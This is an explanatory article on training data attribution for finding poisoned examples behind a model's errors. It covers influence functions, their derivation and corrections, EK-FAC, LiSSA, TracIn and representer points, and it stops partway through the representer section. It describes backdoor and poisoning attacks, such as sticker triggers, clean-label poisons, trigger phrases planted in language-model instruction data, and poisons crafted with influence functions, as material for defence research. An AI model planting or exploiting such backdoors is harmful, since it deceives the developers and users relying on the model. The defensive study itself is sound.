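# Tracing Model Errors to Poisoned Training Examples with Influence Functions and Data Attribution

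## What does it mean to trace a model's error to poisoned training examples?

Training data attribution is the study of how much each training example contributed to a particular behavior of the trained model. If a model makes a damaging mistake and someone suspects that an outsider tampered with the training data, an investigator can use attribution to try to rank the training examples by how likely they are to have caused the mistake.

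A training example pairs an input with the answer the model should give, such as a photograph with the label "stop sign". The model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and modern networks have millions or billions of them. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A model that gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that photograph, and a model that gives it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. Training searches for parameters that make the total loss over all the examples small.

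An example's gradient gives the direction of parameter change that would raise its loss fastest, and how steeply the loss would rise. For each batch of examples, the training program moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, usually making many passes through the data. The changes from all the examples add up, and the finished parameters contain no record of which example caused which change. Attribution methods are designed to work around this problem.

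### Poisoned examples and backdoors

In a data poisoning attack, someone slips crafted examples into the training set to manipulate the resulting model. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers by goal. Some want to ruin the model's overall performance, which tends to show up as soon as anyone tests it. Others want the model to misread one particular input, or want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern called the trigger. Developers often collect large training sets from the open web and other unchecked sources, and no one can inspect every item.

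The standard example is a stop sign with a sticker on it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs and a network that classifies signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They copied stop-sign images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each copy, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and trained the network on the result. The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The rate was 93.7% for a sticker with a flower on it and 94.2% for one with a bomb. On ordinary images, the network with the yellow-square backdoor averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, so a buyer who tested it on a normal validation set would not have noticed a problem. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and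 the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### The attacks that serve as test beds

Researchers who study attribution usually plant the poison themselves, because otherwise they would not know which examples a method should find. They often use the same few attacks.

The most common poison is the BadNets patch, a small mark added to the corner of some training images, which are also given a false label. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used it to poison 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The model learns from the poisoned images to assign anything with the mark to the attacker's class.

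Frequency triggers plant the same kind of rule with a mark that is much harder to notice. An image combines slow changes in brightness and colour (low frequencies) with abrupt ones such as edges (high frequencies). In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found that existing triggers left high-frequency traces strong enough for a simple detector to catch 98.5% of the triggered images. They then made smooth triggers without those traces. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the smooth pattern covers the whole image, and the attacker also changes the label.

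*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses no trigger. The attacker makes imperceptible changes to a few training images so that the trained model misclassifies one specific image, which the attacker never alters. This is a clean-label attack because the changed training images keep their correct labels. In the paper's example, the attacker wants a luggage scanner to classify one particular bag as safe, and the system appears to work perfectly until that bag arrives. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, changing 0.1% of the training images was enough for the attack to work.

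Convex-polytope poisons, an attack by Zhu and colleagues, also have correct-looking labels and target a single image that the attacker leaves unaltered. The poisons lie close to that image in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers the network computes before it settles on a label. The attack suits cases where the victim fine-tunes a network someone else has trained, which means training it a little further on new data. Geiping and colleagues report that such attacks weaken considerably when the victim trains from scratch.

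The usual test bed for text comes from Wallace and colleagues, who swapped words in training sentences so that a sentiment classifier misjudged a phrase the attacker chose. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) reproduced the attack with 67,349 clean sentences and 50 poisoned ones, which made up 0.07% of the data.

Language models are also vulnerable because developers train them in stages, and Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker can target each stage. The stage that matters most for attribution experiments is instruction tuning, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on requests paired with good answers. An attacker who gets a trigger phrase into some of those pairs can train the model to give the kind of response the attacker wants when a request contains the phrase, and to behave normally otherwise.

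### Influence as a counterfactual

To say that a training example caused an error is to make a claim about a model that nobody has trained. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, put the question in that form: how would the model's prediction differ if this example had been missing from the training set? The prediction under investigation is the query, and the change in it is the example's influence. One can write it as a subtraction:

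influence of an example on a query = (loss on the query after training without the example) − (loss on the query after training on everything)

Suppose the query is a stop sign with a sticker, which the model calls a speed limit with probability 0.95. To find what supports that wrong answer, the investigator computes the loss as if "speed limit" were correct, which gives about 0.05. If training without some example lowered the probability to 0.80, the loss would rise to about 0.22. That example's influence would be +0.17, which means it supported the error. If the investigator used the true label instead, the same example would have a negative influence, because removing it moves the model towards the right answer. Papers differ in which label they use, so the signs of their influence scores differ too.

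Leave-one-out retraining measures a training example's influence directly, by removing the example, training the model again, and comparing the results. Statisticians applied this idea to regression models decades ago and called it case deletion. Covering a training set of n examples takes n + 1 trained models, so 50,000 examples require 50,001. At ten minutes a run, which is quick for a neural network, training them all on one machine would take about 347 days. Koh and Liang call the approach "prohibitively slow".

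Even that figure is too low, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. Two runs on identical data give somewhat different models, and this difference can easily hide the effect of one missing example, so researchers have to repeat each run and average the results. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), the number of models needed per example grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many. Twenty repeats for each of 50,000 examples already means a million training runs. Further queries then take little compute, since each stored model only has to process the new input, but few people will ever train that many models. The field therefore relies on attribution scores, which estimate influence. Influence functions, for example, approximate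 the effect of removing an example, using only the trained model.

Poisoned examples are harder to trace because they come in groups. If one stickered stop sign is removed from a set of 500, the model can still learn the same rule from the other 499, so the backdoor most likely survives and the leave-one-out influence of that image is close to zero. The same is true of each of the 500 images, although together they account for the whole error. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) defines the group effect of a set as the change that follows from removing the entire set and retraining. Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their survey that, for examples that resemble one another, the group effect is often larger than the sum of the separate influences. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which Goel and colleagues removed a random half of the poisoned images in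 a BadNets-style attack and retrained the model, but the backdoor remained.

So leave-one-out retraining measures exactly how removing one example changes the model, but to trace poison we need to know the effect of removing a set of examples together. Testing every possible set is infeasible, because the number of ways to pick 500 examples from 50,000 has more than 1,200 digits.

### Starting from a failure, or without one

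Attribution starts with a query, which an investigator uses to score and rank every training example before working down the list. The query may come from users who notice odd behaviour in a deployed system, or from staff who deliberately attack their own model to find weaknesses. Li and colleagues argue that any such tracing needs at least one affected input, and they designed their method to need only one.

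Tracing is a different task when nobody has seen the model fail. The defender may be suspicious only because the data came from strangers, and any input could be the one that fails. In the luggage example, it would be one bag among millions. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat finding the attacked inputs as a separate task from finding the poisoned examples behind them, and knew of no earlier work on finding attacked inputs beyond very simple settings. A defender can also look for unusual training examples without starting from a particular input, but this flags many examples that are unusual without being poisoned.

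Both jobs require access that outsiders rarely have. The defender needs the trained model's parameters and the exact data it was trained on, including the poisoned examples. Some methods also require checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, and the learning rates (step sizes) used at the time. A defender who kept only the final model would have to train again to recover these. A trusted set of clean examples would be useful, though Hammoudeh and Lowd do without one.

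The stop-sign case shows how the requirement can fail. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to do the training. The customer may have a perfect copy of the original data but never see the images the firm added. The firm could even set the parameters by hand, in which case attribution could not find the source of the error because no training example caused it.

### Measuring success

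Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged. Some papers call recall the true positive rate.

Because poisoned examples are rare, a method can have excellent recall and still flag mostly clean examples. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training examples are poisoned, and a method flags all of them along with 5% of the 49,500 clean ones. It flags 2,975 examples in total, of which 2,475 are clean, so its recall is 100% but its precision is about 17%. The method of Li and colleagues had similar results on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned examples, reaching 17.6% precision at 99.1% recall on the patch attack and 13.3% precision at 100% recall on the frequency trigger.

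Whether 17% precision is enough depends on how the investigator uses the flagged examples. Deleting them all and retraining would remove 2,475 clean examples, about 5% of the data, and an image classifier may well lose little accuracy as a result. Reading through them to learn how the attacker worked would be slow, because most of them are clean. Precision also drops quickly as poisoned examples get rarer. With 50 instead of 500 and the same 5% error rate, it falls to about 2%.

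Both measures also depend on the threshold the investigator sets. A lower threshold catches more poison but also flags more clean examples. Plotting precision against recall at every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUPRC, summarizes the whole ranking in one number. A ranking that puts every poisoned example above every clean one scores 1. A random ranking scores about the share of examples that are poisoned, 0.01 in the example above, so an AUPRC of 0.3, though low in absolute terms, is thirty times better than chance. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose this measure because clean examples heavily outnumber poisoned ones. With data this imbalanced, a better-known alternative, the area under the ROC curve, makes rankings look better than they are, because it plots recall against the share of clean examples flagged by mistake. The score in the worked example has only 17% precision,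 but its area under the ROC curve would be at least 0.95.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which a model does what the attacker wants. For the yellow square it was 90.3%. An attack on a single image either works or fails on any given model, so experimenters average over many runs with different targets. The rate is most informative after the flagged examples are deleted and the model is retrained, since it then shows whether the deletions included the examples that mattered, even if some poison remains. Li and colleagues count an attack as removed when the rate drops below 5%. They also report accuracy on clean test images, because discarding most of the training set would probably lower the rate that far too.

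## How do influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example?

Influence functions use calculus instead of retraining to estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. They then extrapolate from that small change to estimate the effect of removing the example altogether. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd data points can distort an estimate. Hampel introduced influence functions there in 1974, two years after Jaeckel described a closely related method, the infinitesimal jackknife, in a Bell Laboratories memorandum. From the late 1970s Cook, and later Cook and Weisberg, used similar mathematics to find the observations that most affected a regression. Their data sets were small (one paper from 1980 had 24 observations and 10 parameters), so they could concentrate on exact answers. In 2017 Koh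 and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning, with approximations that make it practical for much larger models.

### The derivation

Suppose training on n examples has found the parameters with the lowest average loss, and now give one example, z, a little extra weight, ε. Training would then minimise

average loss over all n examples + ε × (loss on z)

and would end at slightly different parameters. Setting ε to 1/n has the same effect as adding a second copy of z. Setting it to −1/n cancels z out of the average, which amounts to deleting it. The influence function is the rate at which the best parameters move as ε leaves zero, and multiplying that rate by −1/n gives an estimate of what deletion would do.

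To find the rate, start from the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum. Let g be the gradient of the loss on z, and let Δ be the shift from the old best parameters to the new ones. The gradient of the average loss was zero before the shift. After it, the gradient is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The Hessian describes how strongly the loss curves in each direction, so HΔ is the slope that builds up as the parameters move away from the old minimum. At the new minimum this slope must cancel the pull of the extra weight:

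HΔ + εg ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹g

The approximation drops terms that are negligible when ε is tiny. With ε = −1/n it becomes

parameter change after removing z ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹g

What remains is to turn a change in parameters into a change in the query. The investigator picks a behaviour measure, the number that stands for the query in the calculation, such as the loss on it, and computes its gradient q. Multiplying q and the parameter change entry by entry and adding up the results gives the attribution score:

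influence of z on the query ≈ (1/n) qᵀH⁻¹g

When the measure is a loss, a positive score again means that z supports the answer the investigator treated as correct. Koh and Liang define their basic quantity as the effect of adding weight to an example, which reverses the sign. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) therefore interpret a positive value to mean that the example harms the prediction.

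An example that the model fits badly has a large gradient, so outliers and wrong labels tend to score high. The inverse Hessian divides by the curvature of the loss over the whole training set, so an example can move the parameters much further in directions that few training examples constrain than in directions that many do. Koh and Liang showed the Hessian's importance with a model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt. When they included it, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

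The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth enough to have second derivatives and strictly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Without strict convexity, the Hessian may have no inverse and there may be no single new minimum to move to. The derivation also assumes that training has reached the lowest point, because it starts from a gradient of zero. Logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each input feature one weight per class, meets these assumptions if the developer adds a small penalty on large weights. Koh and Liang trained such a model on 55,000 handwritten digits, picked a test digit it got wrong, and retrained without each of the 500 training images with the largest scores, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

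Smoothness matters in practice too. The same paper tests a support vector machine, whose loss falls in a straight line to a sharp corner at zero and then stays flat. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so it doesn't show how close an example is to the corner, and the scores came out much too large. Computing the scores on a loss with a slightly rounded corner raised their correlation with retraining to 0.95, even though the model was still trained on the original loss. Neural networks break all of the assumptions, and on deep networks the scores can be far from what retraining would show.

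### A worked example: the mean of four numbers

Even when all the assumptions hold, the formula has an error that can be calculated by hand in a simple case. Suppose a model has a single parameter, which it outputs for every input, and is trained with squared loss on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The best parameter is the mean, 4. Without the 10, the mean is 2, so removing the 10 changes the output by −2.

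The influence function uses the gradient of the loss on the removed example and the Hessian of the average loss. The loss on the 10 is (4 − 10)², and its gradient is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12. The second derivative of a squared loss is 2 everywhere, so the Hessian of the average is 2. The predicted change is therefore (1/4) × (−12)/2 = −1.5, which is a quarter smaller than the actual change of −2.

The estimate falls short because the formula uses the curvature of the full training set, including the example being removed. The total curvature of the four numbers is 8, so the formula gives −12/8 = −1.5. Without the 10, the total curvature of the remaining three is 6, and −12/6 gives the correct −2.

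Adding a second 10 makes the data 1, 2, 3, 10, 10, with a mean of 5.2. Removing both tens changes the mean by −3.2. Influence functions are additive, so the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Each ten has a gradient of −9.6 and the total curvature is 10, so the estimate is −0.96 for each ten and −1.92 for both, only 60% of the true change. For a mean, the formula always recovers a fraction (n − k)/n of the effect of removing k out of n points, so the estimate becomes less accurate as the group's share of the data grows.

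Scores can also overstate the effect of removing an example. Suppose the query is a new case whose correct value is 2, and the behaviour measure is its loss. With the first data set the loss is (4 − 2)² = 4, and removing the 10 reduces it to 0, a change of −4. The gradient of this loss is 4, so the formula predicts a change of 4 × (−1.5) = −6. The straight-line estimate overshoots because the loss flattens out near its minimum.

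Real data show the same pattern. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* tests logistic regression on five data sets, retraining without each of 1,700 groups per data set that contain between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Most of the groups were chosen to be as difficult as possible, for example by clustering similar examples or collecting those with the highest scores. The predictions usually fell short of the actual effects, sometimes by a lot, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example, as in the calculation just above. Even so, predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The paper proves that underestimation must occur in some special cases, including the removal of several copies of one example, such as the two tens. It also constructs cases where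 the pattern breaks down, so the good ranking is an empirical finding and is not guaranteed in general.

### Correcting for leverage

Recomputing the Hessian without the removed group and then taking a Newton step avoids the outdated curvature. A Newton step moves to the minimum of a quadratic curve with the given slope and curvature, so it is exact for squared loss. With both tens removed, the remaining curvature is 6 and the gradients of the tens add up to −19.2, so the step is −19.2/6, which gives the correct −3.2. However, each group needs its own matrix inversion, and an investigator who doesn't yet know which examples are poisoned has far too many groups to try.

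Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a compromise. They take a Newton step for each example separately and then add up the results, as one would with ordinary influence functions. For logistic regression and similar models this requires no new inversions, because the Newton step for example i equals its ordinary influence multiplied by

1 / (1 − hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the example's leverage. Leverage is the share of the curvature, along the direction in which the example pulls, that the example itself supplies. In logistic regression with two classes it is p(1 − p) × xᵀH⁻¹x, where x is the example's list of input features, p is the probability the model assigns to one of the classes, and H is here the Hessian of the summed loss rather than the average. An example with a leverage of 0.01 hardly needs correcting. At 0.9 the ordinary score is ten times too small.

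For a mean, every point contributes equally to the curvature, so each has a leverage of 1/n. In the first data set, the 10 has a leverage of 1/4, and dividing its estimate of −1.5 by 3/4 gives exactly −2. In the second, each 10 has a leverage of 1/5, so dividing its estimate of −0.96 by 4/5 gives −1.2, and the two sum to −2.4.

| Training data | Removed | True change | Influence function | Rescaled |
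|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | the 10 | −2 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10, 10 | one 10 | −1.2 | −0.96 | −1.2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10, 10 | both tens | −3.2 | −1.92 | −2.4 |

Rescaling correctly estimates the effect of removing either ten alone, but the sum of the two estimates misses a quarter of the effect of removing both, because each correction is calculated with the other ten still in the training set. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that their estimate stays close to the full Newton step when different examples push the model's parameters in nearly unrelated directions. Two identical tens push them in the same direction, and fifty images with the same sticker probably do nearly the same.

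The improvement is large where examples are less alike. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regression on features from photographs, emails and sound recordings, then removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples at a time and retrained. Across the five tasks, the rescaled estimates mostly matched the retrained results or came close, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. On a cat-versus-dog task with 9,600 images and 2,048 features, the ordinary scores ranked the groups in the wrong order, because the amount of error depended on how a group was chosen. The rescaled scores were less accurate on the sound recordings. Rubinstein and Hopkins also varied the amount of data, using film reviews. The two methods agreed when there were many more reviews than features, but only the rescaled version stayed accurate as the number of reviews shrank.

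Their theory supports the same conclusion. For linear regression on random data with n examples and d features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new guarantee covers the removal of up to about n/√d examples. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions covers only about n/d². With 10,000 examples and 100 features, the new guarantee covers about 1,000 removals and the earlier one covers about one. Both guarantees describe the worst case, and ordinary influence functions often do better than theirs.

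Rubinstein and Hopkins also describe some simple poisons that the unscaled scores miss and the rescaled scores detect, although they don't expect their method to be a secure general defence. All their experiments use logistic regression, and the rescaling still requires an inverse Hessian.

### What Koh and Liang did with the method

Koh and Liang's paper already contained most of the uses that matter for tracing poison, including finding the cause of an error they had planted. They trained a logistic regression model on records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of these had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four, of whom three had returned. The retrained model misclassified many of the children in the test set. Its weights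 did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then scored the whole training set using one misclassified child as the query. The four remaining children had scores 30 to 40 times as large as anyone else's. This was an easy case because the model was convex and there were only four examples to find.

Influence functions can also be used to create poisoned examples. They can estimate how the loss on a test image would change if someone altered the pixels of a training image, and an attacker can use that estimate to choose alterations that increase the loss. Koh and Liang took a network already trained on other images, retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish using 1,800 photographs, and attacked each of the 591 test images (out of 600) that it classified correctly. Altering one training photograph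 for each test image flipped 57% of the predictions, altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. The labels stayed correct, and each altered photograph rounded to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original, so nobody could have seen a difference. Saving the photographs as ordinary 8-bit image files would therefore have undone the attack. Altering ambiguous photographs, such as one with both a dog and a fish in it, was most effective.

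Koh and Liang's third use needs no failed prediction. Self-influence is the influence of a training example on the model's loss on that same example, and the formula for it follows from using the example as its own query:

self-influence of z ≈ (1/n) gᵀH⁻¹g

Self-influence estimates how much worse the model would do on a training example z if z had not been in the training set. A high value means that the rest of the data gives little support for the example's label, as expected if the label is wrong. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the self-influence scores are 4.5, 2, 0.5 and 18, so the 10 stands out.

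Koh and Liang tested self-influence on a spam filter. They flipped the labels on a random 10% of 4,147 emails and simulated a person who checks emails one at a time and corrects any wrong label. This person found the flipped labels sooner when checking emails in order of self-influence than when checking them at random or starting with those that had the highest loss. Unlike randomly flipped labels, though, poisoned examples usually support one another. With the second 10 in the data, the self-influence of each 10 drops to 9.2, not far above the 7.1 of the ordinary 1.

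### The inverse Hessian in a neural network

For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p × p entries. For a network with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, that is a trillion entries, or about four terabytes at four bytes each, and the work of inverting the matrix grows with the cube of p. The calculation is still possible for two reasons. The investigator only needs H⁻¹q, a single list of p numbers for each query, which can then be multiplied with the gradient of every training example. A program can also multiply the Hessian by a list of numbers without storing the matrix, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

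The Hessian still has to be adjusted before it is inverted. Training usually stops before the parameters reach a minimum, and a network's loss isn't bowl-shaped, so the curvature is negative in some directions and close to zero in many. Dividing by a curvature of 0.0001 multiplies that part of the gradient by 10,000, and a tiny measurement error then dominates the score. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, the factor falls from 10,000 to about 99. Damping has the same effect as penalizing movement away from the current parameters, so it also changes the estimate, most strongly in flat directions.

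Damping alone fixes negative curvature only if λ is large enough to outweigh it, so many researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. A network's loss curves both because it is a curved function of the network's outputs and because the outputs are a curved function of the parameters. The Gauss–Newton matrix includes only the first source of curvature and treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. With the usual losses, its curvature is never negative, so adding any positive λ makes it invertible.

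With these changes, the formula no longer estimates the effect of retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that it instead estimates what they named the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how the trained network's parameters would change if the weight on one example were raised or lowered, with penalties for changing the network's outputs on the training data and for moving the parameters. It is well defined even for a network that has not converged, but it covers only changes near the trained network, whereas an investigator would like to know the effect of retraining without the example.

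There are two common ways to compute the inverse. LiSSA, short for linear-time stochastic second-order algorithm, comes from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan, who designed it to speed up training in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016). Koh and Liang adapted it for influence functions. It starts from the query's gradient q and repeats one update:

new estimate = q + old estimate − (curvature × old estimate)

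For a model with a single parameter, q = 1 and a curvature of 0.5, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 1/0.5 = 2. Each step takes little compute because it uses the curvature of only a few randomly chosen training examples, and averaging several runs reduces the noise. In practice, one first scales the curvature down so that it never exceeds 1, because otherwise the estimates can grow without bound. On the handwritten digits, Koh and Liang got accurate scores from ten runs of 5,000 steps with one example per step. That is 50,000 draws, fewer than the number of training images.

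LiSSA converges slowly in flat directions. If the curvature is 0.01, the correct inverse is 100, but the estimate reaches only about 64 after a hundred steps. A damping term of 0.01 speeds up convergence, but the estimate then converges to 50. On neural networks, LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and it has to start again for every query.

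EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, does most of its computation once and reuses the results for all queries. Martens and Grosse published the uncorrected version, K-FAC, in 2015 as an aid to training, and George and colleagues added the correction in 2018. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply EK-FAC to influence functions. The method ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block of the Gauss–Newton matrix. It approximates each block by combining two much smaller matrices. One records how the layer's inputs vary together across the data, and the other does the same for the gradients at the layer's outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a block of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries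 each, which are easy to invert.

This shortcut ignores the relationship between inputs and output gradients, and the eigenvalue correction fixes part of the resulting error. The two small matrices together determine a set of directions in the layer's parameters and a curvature along each direction. EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces the curvatures with ones measured from the network's actual gradients, which requires storing another million numbers for the example layer. Damping then only requires adding λ to each measured curvature. Grosse and colleagues set λ for each layer to a tenth of that layer's average measured curvature.

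"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" compares EK-FAC with LiSSA on small regression tasks, image classifiers and a language model with 810 million parameters. It measures how well each method's scores correlate with the proximal Bregman response. The paper considers retraining the wrong standard for comparison, and retraining the largest of these models would also have taken far too much computation. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA on all the tasks and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both did better than a plain dot product of the query and training gradients, which leaves out the Hessian. On the language model, the training texts that the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable relationship to the query.

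Zhu and Cangelosi argue that for large models EK-FAC's error is significantly smaller than LiSSA's. They reason that LiSSA's error shrinks slowly with each step and carries sampling noise, while EK-FAC's depends only on how well it has measured the curvatures. But their derivation assumes that EK-FAC has found the right directions and that only the curvatures can be wrong, which leaves out the error from the approximation itself. LiSSA can also get arbitrarily close to the exact inverse with enough steps, which EK-FAC can't do. Measurements by Grosse and colleagues support the more modest claim that the two methods are about equally accurate and EK-FAC needs much less compute per query. EK-FAC doesn't reduce the other large computation, the gradient of every training example, which for a language model's full training corpus takes about as much compute as the original training run.

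## How do TracIn and related methods use the record of training?

Influence functions use only the finished model. Developers usually save checkpoints during training, and some can repeat the whole run, so there is often a record of how the model changed as it learned from each example. Several attribution methods use that record. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the simplest, TracIn, short for "tracing gradient descent influence". TracIn needs only gradients, checkpoints and a loss function. It doesn't invert a Hessian or assume that training has reached a minimum.

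### From drops in loss to dot products

Suppose a training program uses one example at a time and measures the loss on the query before and after every step. Any fall in that loss must come from the example used in the step. An example's ideal TracIn score is the total over the whole run:

ideal score of z = sum, over every step that used z, of (query loss before the step − query loss after it)

As before, a positive score means that z supported the answer used to compute the loss. The scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the fall in the query's loss over training. In the traffic-sign case, an untrained network with three classes gives "speed limit" a probability of about one in three, so the loss is 1.10. If training raises that probability to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05 and the scores sum to 1.05.

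Nobody can compute this in practice, because the developer would have to know the query while training was still running. Real training also uses batches of many examples, and the fall in loss after a batch doesn't show which examples helped. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the assumption that training uses one example at a time unrealistic, since training that way would be far too slow.

An approximation gets around both problems. A training step moves the parameters by −η × g, where η is the learning rate and g is the example's gradient. If the step is small, the change in the query's loss is close to the dot product of that movement with the query's gradient q, the same entry-by-entry multiplication and sum that influence functions use. So

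fall in query loss ≈ η × (q · g)

with both gradients taken at the parameters of that moment. In a batch of b examples each one contributes 1/b of the movement, so each gets η/b × (q · g). Adding these amounts over every step that used z gives its TracIn score. Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on a network with 240,000 parameters that reads handwritten digits. Across 100 test images, the predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the measured change. The formula holds for plain gradient descent, and optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each parameter separately, need a modified version.

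### Scoring at checkpoints

Even the approximate sum needs the parameters from every step, and few developers keep them. TracInCP, the version that people use in practice, replaces them with a handful of saved checkpoints:

TracInCP score of z = sum, over the saved checkpoints, of η × (q · g)

TracInCP, the checkpoint version of TracIn, scores every training example at every checkpoint, whether or not the example was in a recent batch. Its derivation assumes that between one checkpoint and the next, training uses each example exactly once and the learning rate stays constant.

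The calculation is short enough to do by hand for a model with two parameters. Take a learning rate of 0.1, two checkpoints, one poisoned example and one clean one:

| Checkpoint | Query gradient | Poisoned example's gradient | Its contribution | Clean example's gradient | Its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 | (0, 3) | 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 |
| Second | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | (1, 3) | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |
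| Total | | | 0.21 | | 0.40 |

The clean example scores almost twice as high as the poisoned one, so an investigator working down the ranking would check the clean example first. The arithmetic is correct, and at the second checkpoint the poisoned example's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the query's.

The same numbers show why TracInCP is less noisy than TracIn. If two identical copies of the poisoned example are each used once, one in a batch at the first checkpoint and the other in a batch at the second, TracIn gives the early copy 0.20 and the late copy 0.01, while TracInCP gives both 0.21. Hammoudeh and Lowd saw this noise in TracIn when they trained a network to tell frogs from aeroplanes and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. During the third pass through the data, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude, so a zero's TracIn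 score depended heavily on which batch it landed in. TracInCP ranked the zeros much better than TracIn did. Batch order still affects TracInCP indirectly, through the saved parameters.

TracInCP isn't always the better choice. It did slightly worse when Garima and colleagues looked for wrong labels among handwritten digits. It also takes more compute, because it needs a gradient for every training example at each checkpoint. They reduced the work by using only the last layer's gradients and compressing each gradient with a random projection. For a network trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, they used three checkpoints and 1,472 numbers per gradient.

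The paper recommends saving checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily, not at the very start of training, when it fluctuates. Checkpoints saved after the loss levels off add little because the gradients are tiny by then. On the digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full TracIn scores better than the last checkpoint did. On CIFAR-10, the checkpoint from the 30th pass through the data turned up more mislabelled deer and frogs, and the one from the 150th turned up more mislabelled trucks.

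That CIFAR-10 experiment is the paper's main evidence for the method. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels to the most plausible wrong class and ranked the images by self-influence. The top fifth of the TracInCP ranking held more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for the two other methods, one of which was influence functions. All three methods used only the last layer, so the comparison is weak evidence about influence functions computed on a whole network.

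### Credit for an example and the effect of removing it

Garima and colleagues argue that TracIn is better than leave-one-out influence when the training set contains copies or near copies. Each of the 500 stickered stop signs has a leave-one-out influence close to zero, but TracIn gives each one credit for the training steps that used it. TracIn has this advantage for tracing poison because it divides up the credit for what happened in one training run, instead of estimating what a model trained without the example would do.

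The two quantities can rank training examples very differently. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with logistic regression on pictures of clothing, where they could compute both quantities exactly. They ranked the training examples by the effect of one extra gradient step on each, and then by the effect of giving each a little more weight and letting the model settle at its new minimum, which is what influence functions estimate. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated. TracIn and influence functions can therefore disagree about which examples caused an error even if both have been computed correctly.

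### Representer points

The other rival in the CIFAR-10 comparison, representer points, uses no record of training. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, look only at a classifier's last layer, which turns the network's internal representation of an input, f, into one score per class. Suppose the developer trained this layer with a penalty of λ times the sum of its squared weights. Wherever the gradient of the loss plus the penalty is zero, the pull of the training examples exactly balances the pull of the penalty. The layer's weights are then a weighted sum of the training examples' representations, and the query's score for a class breaks up in the same way:

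class score for the query = sum, over all training examples i, of αᵢ × (fᵢ · f)

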